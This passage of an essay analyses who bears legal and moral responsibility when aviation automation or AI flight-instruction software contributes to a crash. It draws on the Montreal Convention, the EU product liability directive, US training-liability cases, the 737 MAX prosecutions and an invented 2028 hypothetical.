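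Neither rule makes an exception for automation, so a pilot who lets software fly remains in command. But 91.3 doesn't make the pilot the only responsible party, and it doesn't protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. It also depends on the pilot being able to decide. An unconscious pilot can't, and the Lion Air captain had final authority over an aircraft containing software that Boeing hadn't told him about.

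In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggested that regulators ask every applicant to say who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. EASA didn't propose an answer, but the FAA points to the system's designer.

### The airline pays first

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs most passenger claims from international flights. An airline is liable if an accident kills or injures a passenger on board or while they are getting on or off. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

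The treaty sets its limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies. Since December 2024, the airline has had to pay proven losses of up to 151,880 SDR per passenger, a little over $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. Only the passenger's own fault can reduce this liability. Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by proving that neither it nor its employees or agents were negligent, or that someone else's negligence was the sole cause.

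Suppose a hidden software fault brings down a well-run airline's aircraft, and a family proves a loss of one million SDR. The airline owes the first 151,880 SDR. It may be able to avoid paying the other 848,120 SDR, in which case the family would have to pursue the manufacturer for it.

A crash is an accident, but some events are harder to classify. In 1985 the US Supreme Court defined an accident under the treaty's predecessor as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that on 5 October the court declined to clarify the term in the case of a 14-year-old who died of cardiac arrest on board. A similar dispute could follow if a passenger fell ill and an automatic system flew the plane to a distant airport when a nearer one was open.

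The treaty doesn't cover private flights or flying lessons. Many aircraft with Autoland are privately owned, so their passengers would usually have to rely on ordinary negligence law or a claim against a manufacturer. The treaty also rules out punitive damages, so any punishment would have to come from other parts of the law.

### When a manufacturer has to pay

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. In the United States, state law governs most of these claims. A claimant may argue that the design was unsafe, that the particular item was badly made, or that the warnings were inadequate. Copies of a program are identical, so software disputes usually concern design and warnings.

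In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless.

A victim's family could find it very hard to prove that a neural network was defective. The directive therefore lets a court order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely to be true. A company can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update if it controls the update.

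The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a flight school couldn't use it to recover the price of a wrecked training aircraft. A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

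### Investigators explain without assigning blame

Accident investigators work under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. Their only purpose is to prevent accidents, and the annex keeps their work separate from any process to assign blame or liability. People speak more openly to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use factual material that its investigators collect.

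An accident report that lists a pilot's mistake among the causes is not a legal verdict against the pilot. Investigators can only recommend fixes, and a regulator or company decides whether to make them.

### Two crashes that followed training

Courts have rarely had to decide who is liable for bad flight training. In the two American cases closest to the problem of an AI instructor, the training companies won.

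Gary Prokop bought a Cirrus SR22 in December 2002. It was faster and more complicated than the old Cessna he had been flying, and he wasn't qualified to fly in cloud. The price included two days of training from the University of North Dakota Aerospace Foundation, which Cirrus had hired to provide it. In one lesson, Prokop was supposed to wear a hood that blocked his view outside and practise escaping from cloud by switching on the autopilot and turning back.

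The instructor ticked off the other lessons on a syllabus but left that one blank. He later testified that he had given the lesson and forgotten to record it. Prokop's logbooks didn't show it either.

In January 2003, Prokop took off before dawn, became disoriented in poor visibility and crashed without having used the autopilot. He and his passenger, James Kosak, died. A jury found Cirrus 37.5% at fault, the foundation 37.5% and Prokop 25%, and awarded the two families $19.4 million.

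The plaintiffs in *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corporation* lost their award on appeal. Anderson (2012) wrote for the majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court that a manufacturer must give adequate warnings and instructions but has no duty to train. Cirrus had explained the procedure in handbooks, diagrams and slides. It had promised the missing lesson only in its contract, and in Minnesota breaking that kind of promise can't support a negligence claim.

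Two judges dissented because they thought the jury was entitled to find written instructions inadequate for such a fast aeroplane, especially since the foundation's own training director had testified that pilots have to learn this recovery in the air. The dissent better describes how people learn to fly, given how quickly Prokop would have had to act. But the majority's rule is easier for manufacturers to follow, because they can check whether a handbook is complete more easily than whether a customer has mastered a skill.

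The other case began in June 2001, when a Piper turboprop crashed in Tennessee and killed the pilot and four passengers. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Dallas Airmotive, Inc. v. FlightSafety International, Inc.* (2008), the pilot had finished a course at FlightSafety, a large training company, nine days before the crash. He had never flown a turboprop before the course, which included ten hours in a simulator.

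According to the lawsuit, a part on the left engine failed. The pilot shut the engine down but couldn't feather the propeller (turn its blades edge-on to the airflow). An unfeathered propeller creates a lot of drag. FlightSafety's simulator produced far too little, and the company knew this before it trained the pilot. The FAA had approved both the simulator and the course.

Dallas Airmotive, which had maintained the aircraft, settled with the families and tried to make FlightSafety contribute. The court refused to hear the claim because it was really about "educational malpractice", or bad teaching. Missouri, like most states that have considered the question, doesn't allow such claims. The court gave four reasons:

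- There is no satisfactory standard for judging a teacher.
- A student's attitude, experience and home life make it hard to tell what caused a failure.
- Schools could face a flood of lawsuits.
- Courts would end up supervising how schools are run.

The court distinguished this from an injury during instruction. A woodworking teacher must take reasonable care that students don't hurt themselves on the machines, and a flight school could be liable if a faulty simulator gave someone an electric shock. By the same logic, a student hurt in a training flight has a better claim than a graduate who crashes nine days later because of what the school taught.

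Minnesota's intermediate appeals court also applied the educational malpractice rule in the Prokop case, in a 2011 opinion by Judge Larkin. The state's supreme court decided the case on other grounds and left open whether the rule applied.

### Is an AI instructor a teacher or a product?

Whether the law treats AI flight instruction software as a teacher or a product could decide whether a court hears a victim's claim at all. In Missouri, a software company would prefer to be treated as a teacher, while an injured pilot would prefer to sue over a defective product.

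American courts have faced a similar problem with printed information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. The court suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

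In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida trial judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. This was an early ruling in one case, so it settles little.

Similarly, Europe's new directive covers software, but its introduction explains that information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A company whose AI instructor gave a wrong stall speed could try to argue from this ruling that the software worked and only the information was wrong.

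The argument for treating software as a teacher should fail when the software's whole purpose is to work out the right figure for a particular aircraft, because a student uses that figure as a pilot uses a chart. The argument is stronger when the complaint is about how the software teaches.

| What goes wrong | Which it resembles | Main obstacle for the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| The software invents a speed limit | A product, since anyone can compare the figure with the handbook | The company may argue that the figure is only information |
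| It prompts the student so often that she never learns to work alone | A teacher, since a court would have to judge the method | The rule against educational malpractice claims |
| It tells a student to turn the wrong way during a real flight | A product, or a teacher who injures a student during the lesson | Proving that the student couldn't reasonably have ignored it |
| A human instructor repeats the software's mistake | A teacher for the school and a product for the software company | Each can blame the other |

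The Missouri court's reasons also apply less well to software. A court can check a number against a handbook, and a saved lesson shows exactly what the student learned. The court can find that one number is wrong without supervising how a school is run, but it would still struggle to decide whether a different sequence of lessons would have produced a better pilot.

The Minnesota decision also leaves some room for such a claim. The families never argued that Cirrus's instructions were inaccurate. A manufacturer might breach even the limited duty the majority recognised if it supplied an AI instructor that gave a dangerously false answer.

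### Who was punished for the 737 MAX?

After two 737 MAX crashes, the US government charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, the software that pushed the planes' noses down. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement. The government agreed to drop the charge later if Boeing kept to the terms.

The only Boeing employee to face charges was Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot. His job included giving information to the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he learned in November 2016 of an important change to MCAS and kept it from the group. The FAA then removed MCAS from its training report, so airlines' manuals didn't mention it.

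On 23 March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted a former Boeing test pilot of four counts of wire fraud. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat for officials at Boeing and the FAA (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). One juror told *Flying* magazine that the problem looked more like a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication."

In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the government dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed a new agreement not to prosecute.

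Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks down what Boeing agreed to pay or spend:

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6 million | 21% |
| Fund for the victims' families | $444.5 million | 39% |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes | $455 million | 40% |

Only about a fifth of the money was punishment in the ordinary sense. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public."

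An appeals court rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. In May, it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge back if Boeing breaks the new agreement. Otherwise, the criminal case appears to have ended with no one convicted over the deaths of 346 people. At the appeal hearing, Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal (WTOP News, 2026, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*). Prosecutors had argued that a trial might end in an acquittal.

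The families have had more success with claims for money. The new fund averages about $1.28 million for each person killed, on top of earlier compensation. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. Her mother, Nadia Milleron, said in Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash* that Boeing had accepted responsibility, but that the trial "was not about accountability". Once a company accepts liability, a jury only decides how much it owes, and the family may never learn who at the company made the decisions.

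### Blame that falls on nobody, or on the nearest person

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and influence what it does. In his view, neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully predict its behaviour, so blaming either would be unfair, but there is nobody else to blame. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

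His argument applies best to machines that keep learning in service, which aviation regulators don't currently approve. The maker of a frozen network can't explain every output, but it chose the training data, the operational domain and the release date. If it sells a runway detector without testing it in glare, it is to blame for that choice, even if it couldn't have predicted the particular crash. The ethicist Deborah Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) argues more broadly that complex technology doesn't make a responsibility gap inevitable, and that a gap would result from human choices about how to assign responsibility.

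The reply is weaker when everyone followed the best available methods and the system still failed, because there may be nobody who deserves blame. The law can still make somebody pay through strict liability or insurance, unless a company can use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The 737 MAX case shows that blame can be hard to assign even when the software is rule-based. The work and the knowledge were divided among many people, so prosecutors couldn't prove a crime by the one person they charged.

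The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had the opposite worry, that blame would fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology. Air France 447 is one of her examples.

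Both worries can be right about the same accident. If nobody can establish what the designers did wrong, the pilot's last action may be the only identifiable mistake. Even a sympathetic account can shift the focus to the pilots. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), which rejected the families' challenge, attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. The pilots were unfamiliar with the changes because Boeing hadn't told them. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer describes the same facts as a lie that prevented training that would have saved both aircraft.

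The idea of a crumple zone can also lead people to excuse pilots too much. The Lion Air crew's mistakes contributed to their crash. A fair test is whether the pilot had the information, time and controls needed to prevent the crash. A pilot who had all three and ignored a checklist deserves some blame. Shares of fault in a lawsuit have to add up to 100%, but moral blame doesn't, so criticising a pilot need not excuse the manufacturer.

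Designers should answer for what they assumed pilots would do, operators for the training they chose, and regulators for what they approved. The regulators' part is the hardest to enforce. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that people can't sue the government over how the FAA carries out its checks on aircraft designs. The FAA would therefore rarely have to pay damages, though it still has to answer to Congress and the public.

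### An invented case

In 2028, a turboprop takes off from Munich for Florence with one pilot and four paying passengers. It has a rule-based emergency takeover system like Autoland. At 28,000 feet the cabin slowly loses pressure. The system detects this and announces that it is taking over.

Lack of oxygen is impairing the pilot's judgement, but she feels well, so she cancels the takeover. She learned the system from an AI instructor, which told her she could safely cancel any takeover as long as she felt alert. The procedure in the aircraft's handbook is to put on an oxygen mask and leave the system on. A human instructor signed her off without reading the AI's lesson. She passes out, and the aircraft flies on until it runs out of fuel and crashes, killing everyone on board.

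The pilot had authority. Europe's rules also give the pilot in command final authority, and the designers meant pilots to be able to cancel a takeover. This takeover was correct, but that doesn't make cancelling it illegal. It is harder to decide whether she was still capable of making that decision. The system stayed off after she cancelled, which is usually the right design but in this case removed the last protection.

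The flight was international, so the Montreal Convention applies. If the families of the four passengers each prove a loss of one million SDR, the operator owes them 607,520 SDR in total even if it did nothing wrong. It also owes the remaining 3,392,480 SDR unless it proves that neither it nor its employees or agents were negligent. The operator might argue that the pilot only did what she had learned. The families would answer that the operator let her fly after a lesson that nobody had checked.

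The pilot's own family could sue the AI company under the product liability directive, if the company put the software on the market after 9 December 2026. The company would probably argue that its advice was information and that the pilot should have read the handbook. The operator could also try to recover what it had paid, but in Missouri it would be in the same position as Dallas Airmotive, which paid the families and then couldn't make the training company contribute. The operator would have a much better chance if it had a contract promising accurate lessons.

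The state would probably punish nobody on these facts. The pilot is dead, and one wrong answer from a language model doesn't prove that anyone committed a crime. The human instructor could lose her certificate if the rules required her to check the lesson. The case against the AI company would be far more serious if 40 earlier users had reported the same answer and a manager had decided not to correct it.

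Investigators explain the cause, but the AI company has to start fixing it before they finish. If 3,000 pilots took a lesson and the AI gave 2% of them a false answer, 60 pilots may still believe it. A court might take years to decide who pays, but the company and the flight schools need to find and retrain those pilots within days.

### The records that would decide it

A court would also have to decide whether the false lesson caused the pilot to cancel. She might have done so anyway. Researchers could estimate this by teaching one group of pilots the false advice and another the correct procedure, then giving both a surprise takeover in a simulator and correcting the false advice afterwards:

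*share of cancellations due to the false lesson = (rate after false lesson − rate after correct lesson) ÷ rate after false lesson*

If 40% of pilots cancel after the false lesson and 10% after the correct one, 75% of the cancellations after the false lesson are attributable to it. Many American courts require only that a cause be more likely than not, so this would support the claim. If the rates were 40% and 30%, the share would be 25%, and the case would look much weaker. The estimate assumes that the two groups are alike and that pilots decide in the simulator as they would in flight. The second assumption is doubtful unless the pilots in the simulator are also short of oxygen.

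Other facts can come only from records made at the time.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Cabin pressure, oxygen and flight data | Whether the takeover was correct, and how impaired the pilot probably was |
| The takeover system's log | What triggered it, what message the pilot saw, how long she had and which control she used |
| Earlier activations on the same aircraft | Whether false alarms had taught her to cancel |
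| The saved lesson, with the software version and the documents it drew on | What the AI instructor told her, and where the mistake came from |
| The AI company's error reports and corrections | Whether it already knew |
| The instructor's notes and sign-off | Whether a person checked her knowledge independently |
| The manufacturer's safety assessment | What it assumed a pilot with too little oxygen would do |

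Some of the records investigators need may not exist. Many small aircraft don't have to carry a crash-protected recorder. The company has to save the original conversation from each AI lesson. It can't recreate a lost one by asking the model the same question again, because a language model may give a different answer each time.

The Prokop case depended partly on a blank space in a paper syllabus and an instructor's memory of a lesson given years earlier. Software could keep a much better record, since it can store every question, answer and score. But the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for only six months, unless other law or the system's purpose requires longer. If a pilot took a lesson in January and crashed in September, the logs of that lesson could already be gone. Ten years would be a better minimum, since the European directive normally allows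 claims for that long after a product goes on sale. Schools would need to restrict access to the records, or students might stop asking the AI instructor about things they don't understand.
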